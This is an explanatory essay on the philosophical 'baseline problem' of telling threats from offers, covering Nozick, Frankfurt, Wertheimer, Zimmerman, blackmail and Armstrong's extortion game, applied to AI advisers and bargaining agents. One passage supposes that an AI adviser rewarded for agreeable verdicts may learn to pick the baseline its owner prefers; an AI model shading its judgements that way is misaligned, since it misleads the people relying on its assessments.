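# Can AI advisers tell threats from offers? The baseline problem

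## What is the baseline problem, and why put it to an AI adviser?

People often get others to act by attaching a consequence to the choice. An employer offers to pay you if you work for him, and a kidnapper threatens to kill his hostage unless the family pays. The difference between offers and threats matters because consent given under a serious threat is usually invalid, and a person who does wrong under such a threat usually gets less of the blame. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maximilian Kiener defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions require a situation to compare against, which philosophers since Robert Nozick's 1969 article on coercion have called the baseline. The baseline problem is that people disagree about which situation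 to use, and the same proposal can be a threat under one baseline and an offer under another.

### The robber and the travel salesman

Scott Anderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023), works through two simple cases with a method that he adapts from the philosophers Michael Gorr and Mitchell Berman. A robber stops a passerby. His proposal breaks down into two conditional statements:

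- if she keeps her valuables, he will harm her;
- if she hands them over, he will not.

A travel salesman approaches a customer, and his proposal breaks down in the same way:

- if she pays the price, he will provide a package holiday;
- if she does not pay, he will provide no holiday.

Both men tell someone that they will bring about a certain outcome if and only if she acts in a certain way. Either could put it as "pay, or X happens", where X is an injury in the first case and a summer at home in the second. Only one conditional in each pair will take effect, since the target (the party to whom someone makes a proposal) either pays or does not. If the proposal moves her, it is because she prefers one outcome to the other. The method is therefore to find the outcome she likes less and compare it with the baseline. The passerby likes the injury less, and people who keep their valuables are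 not normally injured for it, so the robber has made a threat. The customer would like going without the holiday less, but that is what normally happens to people who don't pay for one, so the salesman has made an offer.

A threat and an offer can even have the same wording. A robber might say "Your money or your life", and so, loosely speaking, might a pharmaceutical company that sells a life-saving drug. But a patient who declines to pay the company dies of a disease she already had.

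Let *c* be how well the target fares if she complies, counting what she gives up by complying; let *r* be how well she fares if she refuses; and let *b* be how well she fares at the baseline. She has a reason to comply whenever *c* is greater than *r*. The proposal is a threat if *r* is less than *b*, and otherwise an offer. For the passerby, *r* < *c* < *b*, because she would rather lose her purse than her health, and would rather not have met the robber at all. For a customer who thinks the holiday is worth its price, *r* = *b* < *c*. In both cases *c* is greater than *r*, which is enough for either woman to decide what to do today. To tell whether she faces a threat or an offer, she also needs to know *b*, which neither the robber nor the salesman mentions.

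The salesman could say the same words and be making a threat. Suppose the customer paid in full last month, and he now wants a second payment before he hands over the tickets. If she refuses, she has no holiday, just as before. But the baseline is now that she gets the holiday, because she has already paid for it.

These verdicts are easy because every plausible baseline supports them. Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and each of those adjectives can refer either to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. The two are the same in the passerby's case. They differ when the usual course of events is unjust, as with a slave whose owner beats him every day, and the verdict then depends on which baseline is used.

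### Offers, throffers and warnings

The definition of an offer concerns only what happens on refusal, so a bad offer, such as a salesman asking $10,000 for a weekend in a caravan, is still an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* make clear that the relevant preference is a comparison between the two outcomes, so the customer doesn't have to long for one or dread the other. The same notes concede that "proposal" is an odd word for what a robber does, because in ordinary speech people are free to turn a proposal down. Philosophers still use the word because it covers both threats and offers without prejudging which is being made.

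Some proposals, called *throffers*, pair a reward with a penalty. An example is "Sell me your shop for twice its value, or I will burn it down", whose order is *r* < *b* < *c*. By Kiener's short definitions it would be both a threat and an offer, since the owner gains if he sells and suffers if he does not. Under the two-conditional method it is a threat, because the outcome the owner likes less is worse than the baseline. That seems the right result for anyone deciding whether to resist, since a generous price does not help an owner who would rather keep his shop.

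A *warning* is harder to separate from a threat, because it too can describe harm that will follow unless the target changes course. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy (2018)*, an article on the ethics of ultimatums between states, borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson. A dancer who tells his partner that he will accidentally step on her foot unless she keeps time with the music is warning her. If he says he will do it intentionally, he is threatening her. The harm to her foot is the same, but the threatener makes it depend on her compliance in order to get her to comply, while the dancer giving the warning only reports the effect of his clumsiness, which he would gladly change.

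The person who gives the warning need not be the source of the danger. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, imagines a man who plans, for reasons of his own, to beat someone up if she does a certain thing. A third person learns of the plan and tells her. This puts as much pressure on her as a threat would, yet the informant may be doing her a great favour, since he reports a situation that existed before he spoke. A threat creates the situation it describes. (If the informant had put the attacker up to it, his friendly word would be a threat by courier.)

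A robber who bluffs with an unloaded gun is still making a threat, even though he cannot carry it out. Whether a proposal is a threat depends on the outcome that the speaker attaches to refusal and wants the listener to believe in. Anderson compares the difference between a bluffed threat and a false warning to the difference between robbery and fraud.

None of this can be determined from a sentence's wording alone. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, observes that no English sentence is a threat by default. "If you come any closer, I'm going to zap you" may be a threat, or it may come from someone whose sweater is full of static electricity. Speakers exploit this ambiguity to make threats indirectly. In Schiller's example, a parent who does not want to go to the cinema tells the child that there may not be time for the ice cream they had planned. This sounds like a remark about the schedule,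 but the parent controls the schedule.

### What a mistake costs

Even if *c* and *r* are enough to settle what the target should do today, *b* matters once other people can predict how the target will respond. An agent that acts for someone else is ordinarily in this situation.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, who has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. A rival, Alice, announces that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice keeps her word, she spends the $100 and the advertisements harm Bob's business. Suppose, using invented figures, that the market is worth $600 to Bob, the advertisements would cost him $800, and his departure would be worth $900 to Alice.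 On this one occasion the agent does better to give in, because Bob then loses $600 instead of $800. Bob would prefer to lose nothing, but Alice has ruled that out.

The basic case for refusing threats depends on what Alice expects. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the agent will give in, and suppose that she always carries out her threat if it does not. Her average gain from making the threat is then 900*p* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars, which is positive when *p* is more than one in ten. An agent with even a modest record of yielding is therefore worth threatening, both for Alice and for anyone else who has heard about it. If she is sure that the agent never yields, *p* is zero and each threat costs her $100, so she has no reason to make one. Bob then keeps his market and never sees the advertisements. The same reasoning applies to ransom demands and protection rackets.

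The argument holds only if Alice knows about the policy, believes that the agent will stick to it, and would be worse off for carrying out the threat. A rival who would enjoy running the advertisements will not stop, and neither will one who needs to make an example of Bob to warn her other victims. Refusing such a rival costs Bob $800 and may gain him nothing.

An agent that refuses every proposal containing a demand will also turn down good deals. Suppose Alice instead proposes to pay Bob $700 to leave. He values the market at $600 and she values his absence at $900, so he gains $100 and she gains $200. If he declines, he carries on as before. An agent that always refuses would lose this gain and nearly all of commerce, since every seller withholds goods from people who do not pay.

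Bob could give his agent the obvious instruction, "refuse threats and accept good deals", but the agent can follow it only if it can already tell which is which. Oesterheld and colleagues settle this in their example by describing the threatened action as one that harms the target and in which the threatener would otherwise have no interest. Outside an example, nobody supplies that description. Alice might have been planning a comparative advertising campaign for months because she thinks it will sell her product, and now propose to cancel it if Bob leaves. She could use the same words as before. If she would have run the campaign anyway, refusing leaves Bob no worse off than he could have expected, and she has made him an offer. But if the advertisements are false, Bob may reply that he had a right not to face them, whatever Alice was planning, and that her proposal is therefore a threat.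 Some theorists would avoid this dispute by asking which policy Bob would want to be known for, though that test has its own problems.

### Why ask a machine?

In this report, an AI adviser is an AI system that judges proposals on behalf of a person, an institution or another AI agent. It might read letters sent to a company's legal department, check each message a purchasing agent receives before the agent replies, or advise a foreign ministry on an ultimatum. The adviser and the agent that acts may be the same system, as in Bob's case.

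One reason to ask an AI adviser is that it may know more than the person it advises. Whether Alice was going to run her campaign anyway depends on her plans, her budget and her past behaviour, and a system that can read everything she has published and compare her with a thousand other advertisers may judge this better than Bob can. Governments know even less about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Coercion* lists how little each side typically knows of the others' motives, abilities and intentions among the things that make coercion between states hard to assess. An AI adviser could also reason for longer than a person with a deadline, who tends to settle on the first baseline that comes to mind. It could work through several baselines and report whether they lead to the same answer.

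Another reason to consult an adviser is composure. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a coercive threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that it moves the victim whether or not he thinks it reasonable to give in. Few philosophers accept this as a definition of coercion, but it describes some victims, and someone in that state is a poor judge of whether he has heard a threat or an offer. Self-interest also distorts judgement, though less obviously. A tenant facing a rent increase has an interest in calling the landlord's letter a threat, while the landlord has an interest in calling it an offer of another year's lease. An AI adviser has no personal stake in the rent, but that does not make it neutral, because it works for one of them. If its owner rewards it for agreeable verdicts, it may learn to choose the baseline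 its owner likes.

How much an AI adviser could help depends on what makes the baseline problem difficult. Bob and Alice may mostly lack facts. If they would agree on the verdict once they both knew whether the campaign was coming anyway, a better-informed adviser can supply that verdict. But they may agree on every fact and still disagree about values, such as whether a trader has a right to a market free of hostile advertising. It is far from obvious that a more intelligent adviser could resolve that disagreement, or that Alice should accept the result if Bob's adviser claimed to have resolved it. The difficulty may also be strategic. Once Alice knows that Bob's adviser looks at what she would have done anyway, she can begin the campaign before she writes to him, so that stopping it looks like a favour. A cleverer adviser might see through this, but Alice can also hire a cleverer adviser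 to help her plan.

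## Which baselines have philosophers proposed, and where do they disagree?

Almost every baseline that philosophers now defend began as a repair to Nozick's 1969 article, which set out conditions for when one person coerces another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, the coercer wants to keep someone from doing something, and tells her that he will attach a consequence to it that makes it less attractive. She believes him and holds back, at least partly to avoid the consequence. These conditions fit a robbery well, but Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, points out that they may also fit a bookseller who raises his price, since he attaches an unwelcome consequence (no book) to the customer's keeping her money. Nozick used the baseline to distinguish the two cases.

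Most writers follow Nozick in using "coercion" only for threats that work. A target who defies a threat has been threatened but not coerced. An AI adviser speaks before the target has decided, so it mainly needs the distinction these theories draw between threats and offers. The arguments about coercion still matter to that distinction, because many theorists drew it to explain when a promise made under pressure fails to bind.

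### Nozick's two baselines

Suppose a slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unconnected with the slave's behaviour. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave now performs some task. The slave dislikes the task, but less than he dislikes a beating. The *predictive baseline* is what the slave could have expected without the proposal, which is a beating tomorrow. Refusing would leave him no worse off than that, so the proposal is an offer on this baseline. The *moral baseline* is what ought to happen to him, which is that nobody beats him or owns him. The proposal is a threat on this second baseline, because refusing would leave him worse off than he ought to be.

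In Nozick's other well-known case, the two baselines give the opposite results. A dealer normally sells an addict his drugs for $20, but today he will hand them over only if the addict beats up a certain person. The addict could have expected to buy his drugs as usual, and refusing leaves him without them, so on the predictive baseline this is a threat. If dealers ought not to sell drugs at all, though, the addict ought to get nothing, which is what he gets if he refuses, so on the moral baseline this is an offer.

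Nozick also imagined a stranger who makes the same proposal after learning that the addict's usual dealer went to jail that morning. The stranger had nothing to do with the arrest. Nobody was going to sell the addict anything that day, so the proposal is an offer on either baseline, even though the addict is just as desperate and the stranger asks for the same assault in return.

Nozick thought that the slave and the dealer's customer had both received threats, so neither baseline alone could classify both cases correctly. He let the target's preference decide whenever the two baselines diverge. The slave prefers the course of events in which nobody beats him, so the moral baseline applies. The customer prefers the one in which he buys his drugs for $20, so the predictive baseline applies. In the notation of the previous section, *b* is whichever baseline the target ranks higher. A proposal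 is therefore a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than he would be under at least one of the baselines, and an adviser that followed this rule would report more threats than one that used a single baseline.

The rule oddly turns the dealer's proposal into an offer if the customer is trying to quit and would rather nobody sold him drugs. Such a customer prefers the moral course of events, and refusing leaves him there. A defender of Nozick can accept this result, since he loses nothing he wanted to keep. But it means nobody can classify the dealer's proposal without knowing which course of events the customer prefers.

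Michael Gorr (1986) went further and let the target's preference set the baseline in every case. If preferences matter when the predictive and moral baselines diverge, he saw no reason why they should matter less when the two agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this turns ordinary commerce into a series of threats. Employers usually fire people who do no work, and most of us think this is permissible, so the two baselines coincide. But the worker would prefer to be paid for staying in bed. Against that baseline, "do your job or I will stop paying you" is a threat, and so is an electricity company's letter to a customer who has not paid. Gorr could reply that only some preferences should count, but the encyclopedia questions whether anyone can say which, because people can want others to do almost anything. Nozick's own rule avoids this problem by letting the target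 choose between only two courses of events.

### Frankfurt and the butcher's price

The predictive baseline can also classify an ordinary price rise as a threat. A butcher has charged a customer the same price for years, so she could have expected to pay it again, but today he asks for more. If no other butcher is within reach, refusing leaves her without meat she would otherwise have bought for less, so under this baseline he has threatened her. Nozick's rule gives the same result, because she prefers the old price.

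Frankfurt took cases like this as a reason to look for another comparison. In Robert Stevens's reconstruction in *Coercive Offers* (1988), the baseline is what happens if the proposer does not intervene. A proposer usually says that he will intervene if the target does one thing and will not if she does the other. The butcher intervenes by handing over the meat. If he does nothing, the customer has no meat, which is also the result if she refuses. He has therefore replaced yesterday's offer with a worse one. Stevens thinks this is right even for Nozick's dealer, who on this view has merely raised his demand from $20 to an assault. Stevens concedes that his own test, based on how attractive each choice would have been if the proposer had kept silent, makes every price rise by a monopolist partly a threat.

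The comparison fails when the proposer would normally intervene anyway. Suppose a parent tells a child, "I will not give you your pocket money if you continue to misbehave." Paying the money is an intervention, and a child who keeps misbehaving ends up where he would be if the parent did nothing, so the parent has made an offer. Now suppose a magistrate tells an offender, "I will not fine you if you plead guilty." Imposing a fine is an intervention, and an offender who refuses ends up worse off than if the magistrate did nothing, so the magistrate has made a threat. Stevens thinks both verdicts are the wrong way round. The comparison does give the expected answer for the slave, because a beating is an intervention even when it happens every morning, but it classes the cruel owner's proposal and the lenient magistrate's as threats for the same reason.

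Frankfurt's repair specifies when withholding a benefit amounts to a threat. The target must depend on the proposer for the benefit and need it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and the proposer must exploit this by demanding an unfair or improper price. These conditions seem to make the dealer's proposal a threat again, since his customer depends on him, needs the drug, and is asked to commit an assault, which is clearly an improper price. The butcher makes no threat unless he has the customer in his power and takes improper advantage of it.

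Critics found threats that fail the conditions. Stevens imagines someone who owes a rich woman a million dollars and says he will repay her only if she does something for him. She can live well without the money, but he is still threatening not to pay it. Stevens also imagines an employer who catches a worker embezzling and tells her she will lose her job if she continues. She needs the job and the employer asks for nothing unfair, yet he is plainly threatening to dismiss her. David Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, adds a donor who has supported a college for years and says he will stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and may be asking only for justice, but he is still making a coercive threat.

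Someone sympathetic to Frankfurt could answer that these are threats in the ordinary sense, but not the kind that excuses people. It seems right that the embezzler who promises to stop stealing cannot later disown the promise because her employer extorted it. But then an unfair price distinguishes threats that excuse people from threats that do not, rather than threats from offers. The debtor's case suggests that even this distinction depends on some idea of what the target has a right to.

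### Wertheimer and the target's rights

Alan Wertheimer defined the baseline mainly in terms of rights. His book *Coercion* (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard starting point for later work, proposes a two-part test. A proposal is a threat if the proposer indicates that refusing will leave the target worse off than she ought to be, which Wertheimer thought usually depends on whether the proposer plans to violate her rights. The threat coerces her if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This second requirement excludes trivial wrongs, and whether it is met depends on what the threatener demands. The prospect of a beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it does not follow that it would leave her no reasonable choice but to commit a murder.

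The best case for this approach comes from a pair of examples in Michael Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018), which develops them from Wertheimer's discussion. A private pharmacist sells a patient an urgently needed medicine for $50, a fair price that the patient can easily afford. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the medicine free, demands a $50 kickback before he hands it over. In both shops, the patient must pay $50 or go without the medicine. But only the second patient could reasonably ask for his $50 back on the ground that the pharmacist coerced him. The relevant difference seems to be that he already had a right to the medicine. Garnett notes that other details, such as the state's budget or the pharmacist's contract, seem to matter only because they affect who has a right to what.

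If rights set the baseline, people who disagree about rights will disagree about threats. Zimmerman saw this problem in the old argument over whether employers coerce workers who must take bad jobs or starve. Socialists and defenders of free markets both treat the question as one about freedom, and both think that coercion would count against capitalism. On a rights-based account, they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and after that, asking about coercion would add nothing. Wertheimer's method suggests an answer for less sweeping disputes. He built his account from American and common-law decisions about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical procedures, where judges regularly decide what someone had a right to without first deciding whether capitalism is just. This helps when two parties share a legal system and accept its rules, but less when they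 come from different legal traditions or one of them thinks the law itself is unjust.

A moral baseline also makes it hard to describe justified coercion. A gang tells a shopkeeper it will destroy his property unless he pays for protection, and a just state tells him it will confiscate his property unless he pays his taxes. The gang has made a threat. But if the state is justified in penalising tax evaders, an evader who loses his property is no worse off than he ought to be. It follows, as William Edmundson argued, that a just state does not coerce people when it enforces just laws. Most political philosophers, however, have thought that states routinely coerce people and should have a monopoly on coercion.

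Anderson illustrates the difficulty by adding a policeman to the robbery. The robber points a gun at the passerby and demands her wallet, and the policeman points a gun at the robber and tells him to stop. A believer in the moral baseline could say that the policeman's threat is at least slightly wrong and therefore coercive, but threats made in defence of an innocent person do not seem even slightly wrong. Or she could say that the policeman is not coercing anyone. Anderson replies that it would then be hard to explain why the state may stop a private charity from using guns to enforce equally good purposes. The state objects to the charity's method, and we need a name for that method whoever uses it.

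Several defenders of moral accounts, including Wertheimer, accept that an act can be coercive because of some wrong in it and still be justified overall by other considerations. Garnett shows that we could then no longer use coercion to identify which promises fail to bind. Suppose someone will not let you climb into his walled garden until you sign a contract. Restricting your movement is, in itself, a minor infringement of your freedom. If minor infringements are enough to make the police coercive, they make the gardener coercive too, but nobody thinks the contract is void. Edmundson, more consistently, accepts that just law enforcement does not coerce, and concludes that threats in support of just laws need no special scrutiny. This may even be welcome for an agent instructed to refuse threats, because its principal should pay his taxes, but it would be less welcome under a government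 whose laws are only mostly just.

### Zimmerman and the island

Zimmerman wanted to explain what is wrong with the slave owner's proposal without appealing to rights. He started from the idea that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. This idea needs careful wording, because a robbery victim does what she most wants to do once she sees the gun. But she did not want to have to choose between her money and her life. Zimmerman argued that an account that mentions only the robber's breach of duty leaves out this frustrated wish.

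He therefore kept the predictive baseline and conceded that the slave owner makes an offer. He then argued that some offers are coercive. Four conditions have to hold:

- the target would rather have the proposal than go on as he was;
- he would much prefer to have been in some other situation before the proposal came;
- that other situation was feasible;
- the proposer actively keeps him out of it.

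The slave would rather do the task than take the beating, but he would much rather not be a slave, and his owner prevents that. It is enough that the owner stops the slave from freeing himself, even if someone else enslaved him. The owner also can't defend himself by saying that emancipation would ruin him, because in Zimmerman's account the proposer's losses can make an alternative infeasible only when he merely fails to help the target reach it, not when he actively prevents it. These conditions also limit which preferences count, whereas Gorr's account, five years later, still had no such limit. A worker may want wages for no work, but his employer is not actively keeping him from a situation in which he has money without working.

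The account's appeal comes from an example about two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a man on the mainland and abandons him on the beach. The next day he offers the man a job on much worse terms than any mainland job, and says he will not let him starve if he takes it. The second owner, who had no part in the kidnapping, finds the castaway before the first returns and makes him the same kind of proposal. Both owners make offers, since the castaway would otherwise starve, and both exploit him. But only the kidnapper coerces him, because the kidnapper took away his access to mainland jobs.

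The kidnapper's case also shows that the predictive baseline depends on when the prediction starts. On the morning of the proposal the castaway could expect to starve, but two days earlier he could expect to go to work on the mainland. Under Zimmerman's conditions, the prediction starts before the kidnapping, but if a storm had washed the man ashore instead, it would start after the storm.

It is not always clear what counts as keeping someone from a better situation. Zimmerman considers a man who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then offers some to an infected patient at an outrageous price. He is inclined to say that this man coerces the patient, whereas someone who happens to hold the last stock after an accident destroys the rest only exploits him. Intentions may also matter. One prosecutor has a strong case and charges a defendant with trafficking in heroin, and only later thinks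 of accepting a plea to possession in return for evidence against accomplices. Another has a weak case but brings the same charge to frighten the defendant into the same deal. Zimmerman thinks that only the second makes a coercive offer. The two prosecutors could send the same letter, and a reader would need to know their reasons to tell which letter was coercive. This becomes harder when proposers arrange the baseline on purpose.

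An editor of the journal put a harder pair of cases to Zimmerman. In the first, a thief steals a car that its owner needs for work and offers to return it if the owner does a disagreeable task. In the second, a man has taken a car he needs from someone with many cars and has driven it for years. The owner finds it, takes it back, and offers it to him in return for the same task. In both cases, the proposer has removed the target from the situation the target strongly prefers. The only important difference is who owns the car, which is a difference in rights. Zimmerman answered that he had no firm intuition about the second case, and that if his theory gives the best account of what is wrong with coercion, "some intuitions (but not too many) may have to yield."

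Ownership complicates the island case too. Suppose the innocent factory owner has the only boat and keeps the castaway away from it. He is now actively keeping the castaway from the mainland, in the way that any owner keeps others off his property. Whether that makes his job offer coercive seems to depend on whether he is entitled to guard the boat. If we ignore entitlements, far more counts as coercion. The law professor Robert Hale argued in 1923 that private property is thoroughly coercive, because the state enforces an owner's power to exclude others until they meet his terms. A post announcing the paper *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) observes that the same reasoning applies to our bodies, so a person who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the dying patient who needs it. The paper responds by separating two questions. The first, whether someone's institutionally backed power restricts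 another person's options, is a matter of fact. The second, how much the restriction matters, depends on the importance of the lost options, the alternatives that remain, and how directly one person controls another. This stops the kidney case from counting against the view, but it replaces the line between threats and offers with a scale.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the argument over coercive offers may be mostly about words. On this view, the kidnapper coerced the castaway by kidnapping him, and the job offer is only how he profits. That is a fair point about the label, but the castaway still has to decide whether to take the job. The kidnapping affects that decision, because a kidnapper who finds that castaways never sign his contracts has less reason to kidnap more people.

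### Blackmail

A blackmailer tells a married politician that he will send proof of her affair to a newspaper unless she pays him. Suppose he is legally free to send it or keep it to himself, and she has no legal right to his silence. If legal rights set the baseline, refusing leaves her no worse off than she has a right to be, so the blackmailer has offered to sell her something, as the private pharmacist did. Hardly anyone would describe blackmail that way.

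The rights theorist might reply that exposing an affair is morally wrong even where it is legal. Stevens answers with a second blackmailer, who threatens to tell the police that his victim tried to pervert the course of justice. An honest citizen ought to tell them, so on the moral baseline the police already know, and the victim is no worse off than that baseline if she refuses to pay. Yet this is still a threat, and we recognise it as one without first asking whether the secret deserves to come out. Blackmail also counts against a principle that Mitchell Berman proposed as a way to do without baselines. He held that it is wrong to threaten an act if and only if it would be wrong to carry it out, but the second blackmailer is wrong to threaten something he has a duty to do.

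A more promising reply is that the politician may have no right to silence, but perhaps has a right that nobody make money from the choice between silence and exposure. This gives the verdict most people want, that blackmail is a threat. But the only apparent reason to grant her such a right is that blackmail would not be a threat without it.

The predictive baseline does better here. A typical blackmailer would not go to the newspaper if nobody could pay him, so a victim who refuses ends up worse off than she could have expected. But a journalist who was about to publish the story, and now proposes to drop it for a fee, is in the same position as Alice when she had already planned her campaign. The predictive baseline classifies his proposal as an offer, though many people would still call it blackmail.

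Grant Lamond holds that the distinctive wrong in a coercive threat is proposing something because the recipient does not want it. That describes the ordinary blackmailer, who threatens exposure only because the politician dreads it, and it is close to the stipulation in Bob and Alice's case that Alice would otherwise have no interest in the hostile advertisements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that deliberately disadvantaging someone may need no special justification. For example, a host who threatens to seat a rival between two bores at dinner is unkind but within his rights. Anderson adds that many such threats are merely rude. Neither objection matters much if we want only to recognise threats, since a petty threat is still a threat. But an adviser would find Lamond's test hard to apply, because it depends on the reasons of the proposer, who has a strong incentive to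 misreport them.

### Pressure and power

Joel Feinberg tried to do without a baseline by measuring how much pressure a proposal puts on the target's will. In Feinberg's account, a coercer threatens to cause, or fail to prevent, something the target finds unwelcome, and gives some evidence that he means it. The coercer has also interfered with her options so that she cannot both refuse and escape the consequence. Whether he coerces her then depends on how she weighs the consequence against the demand, and Feinberg suggested ways to calculate the resulting "total coercive burden". In the notation used earlier, this judgement is about the gap between *c* and *r* and does not depend on *b*.

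Other accounts also require this gap. Zimmerman holds that a proposal coerces someone only if complying is better for them than refusing by at least some threshold amount. "Your money or your life" meets this threshold, but "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" does not, since most people would rather retie their shoes. When a man says he will throw ink on a $200 blazer unless its owner gives him $199, the gap is one dollar, and Zimmerman admits he does not know what to say.

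Defining coercion by pressure alone has awkward results. An extremely tempting offer can put as much pressure on someone as a threat, so it may count as coercive. Someone terrified of being patted on the back can be coerced by a threat to pat them. The second result is less strange given Feinberg's purpose. He wanted to know whether people had really agreed to something harmful or dangerous, and a terrified person may not have, however silly the cause of the terror. But pressure is a poor guide to whether to resist, since the robber and the company that sells a life-saving drug may exert equal pressure.

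Anderson focuses on the person making the demand rather than the target. He thinks that accounts like Nozick's treat the coercer like bad weather, which presents the victim with a nasty choice and then disappears. A real coercer chooses his victim and looks for her weaknesses. He can raise his demand when she hesitates and come back after she has given in. Giving in may even make him stronger. In Anderson's account, people coerce others by using a power to enforce their decisions, and the central examples of that power are force and violence. A man with a gun has this power, but a child with a water pistol doesn't, even if both say the same words and hope for the same result. A bluffer with an imitation gun gets his power from the fact that other people carry real ones.

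Anderson's account explains why a threat differs from a flood, but it gives a target less help with the cases that divide the other theorists. It counts both the policeman and the robber as coercers, as Anderson intends, so the target needs a separate judgement to decide which of them to obey. Anderson could reply that this separation is an advantage, since we often recognise force before we know whether its use is just. The blackmailer is harder to classify, because he has neither a gun nor much physical power over his victim. Anderson says that economic power and social status can also be used to coerce, but he works out only the case of force in detail.

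Joan McGregor holds that in markets, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on the stronger, the stronger can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious evil, and the stronger takes advantage of this. She does not consider how the weaker party became weak. The innocent factory owner on the island would therefore coerce the castaway just as the kidnapper does, which Zimmerman denies.

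### Whether one concept is enough

Some of this disagreement may arise because philosophers use one concept of coercion to answer several questions. Garnett distinguishes two ideas of coercion. The first marks a serious wrong. When it applies, there is a strong presumption that the coercer acted wrongly, that his victim is not fully responsible for what she did, and that nobody may hold her to what she promised. Garnett accepts a moral baseline for this idea. The second marks something bad in a person's life, which is being subject to someone else's will. Suppose a man tells his devoted partner that he will leave her unless she cuts her ties with her religious community. She has no right to his company, so he does not coerce her in the first sense. But it is still bad for her to live on his terms, and many people would say that he is coercing her.

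Zimmerman compares two men who each offer to rescue a swimmer from deep water in exchange for his life savings. The first man threw the swimmer in, while the second happened to be passing. Zimmerman thinks that the promise to pay is probably void in both cases, but that only the first man coerces the swimmer. If so, exploitation alone can void a promise, and an adviser that finds no threat has not yet shown that a bargain is binding. Responsibility is a separate question, because a threat that excuses someone for signing a false statement may not excuse her for killing a stranger, even if the threatened harm is the same.

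The decision to resist also depends, as it did for Bob's agent, on how threateners will respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that readily excusing people who give in can make threats more profitable. Storms do not respond to incentives, and neither, in the relevant sense, does the passerby at the water's edge. If swimmers were known never to pay for rescue, nobody could profit by pushing them into the water, but no drowning swimmer would be better off because a passerby had kept walking. Some theorists base their definition of a threat on this difference.

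A single baseline is therefore unlikely to serve for consent, responsibility and resistance at once. This explains only some of the disagreement in the table below, because the accounts give different verdicts even when the only question is whether to resist. The table applies each test to some cases that its author did not discuss, and Frankfurt's column includes his three added conditions. Feinberg and Anderson are omitted because pressure and power do not by themselves sort proposals into threats and offers. Evidence that the customer can buy elsewhere at the old price would settle the dispute over the butcher and the dealer, because every account in the table would then classify the proposal as an offer. Similar evidence would not settle the slave case, because everyone already knows what happens each morning.

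| Case | Predictive baseline | Nozick | Frankfurt | Wertheimer | Zimmerman | Facts or values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner will spare his slave a beating in return for a task | Offer | Threat | Threat | Threat | Coercive offer | Values: whether an unjust routine can set the baseline |
| Dealer demands an assault instead of $20 | Threat, if nobody else sells | Threat, if nobody else sells | Threat, if the addict depends on him | Offer | Threat, if nobody else sells | Facts about other dealers; if there are none, values |
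| Butcher raises his price | Threat, if nobody else sells | Threat, if nobody else sells | Offer, unless he exploits a customer in his power | Offer, unless she has a right to the old price | Offer, if she can buy elsewhere | Facts about other butchers; if there are none, values |
| Kidnapper offers the castaway a bad job | Offer, counting from the beach | Threat | Threat | Threat | Coercive offer | Values: whether to count from before the kidnapping |
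| Innocent factory owner offers him the same job | Offer | Offer, unless he has a duty to help | Threat, if the terms are unfair | Offer, unless he has a duty to help | Exploitative offer | Values: what a bystander owes the castaway |
| Blackmailer will expose an affair that he may lawfully reveal | Threat, if he would otherwise keep quiet | Threat, if he would otherwise keep quiet | Threat | Offer, if she has no right to his silence | Threat, if he would otherwise keep quiet | Facts about his plans, and values about her rights |

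## Can a threat be defined by what yielding to it would encourage?

If castaways never signed his contracts, a kidnapper would have less reason to strand them, whereas storms wreck ships regardless. Several writers on AI have tried to define extortion by this difference. They wanted an agent that trades freely but that nobody can profitably extort, and they worked on the problem mostly in posts and comments on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. (Many of those posts use "blackmail" for any kind of extortion, whether or not anyone has a secret to reveal.)

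### Armstrong's game tree

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes extortion as a game with at most three moves. The extorter first makes a threat or does nothing, in which case the "default" (Armstrong's word for the baseline) happens. If he threatens her, the victim surrenders or resists. If she resists, he carries out the threat or drops it.

Suppose a racketeer demands 30 from a shop and says he will otherwise start a fire that would cost the shop 100. Starting it would cost him 10 in risk and trouble.

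| Outcome | Shop | Racketeer |
|---|---|---|
| Default (no threat) | 0 | 0 |
| The shop surrenders | −30 | +30 |
| The shop resists and he starts the fire | −100 | −10 |
| The shop resists and he drops the threat | 0 | 0 |

Armstrong's conditions for extortion are:

- surrender is the best outcome for the extorter, since otherwise the threat has no point;
- surrender is worse for the victim than the default;
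- carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than dropping it, and worse than the default;
- carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

The racketeer meets all of these conditions. Armstrong thinks the last one separates extortion from a "mere threat". In his view, trade negotiations are full of mere threats, because each side's offer implies that it will walk away if the other refuses.

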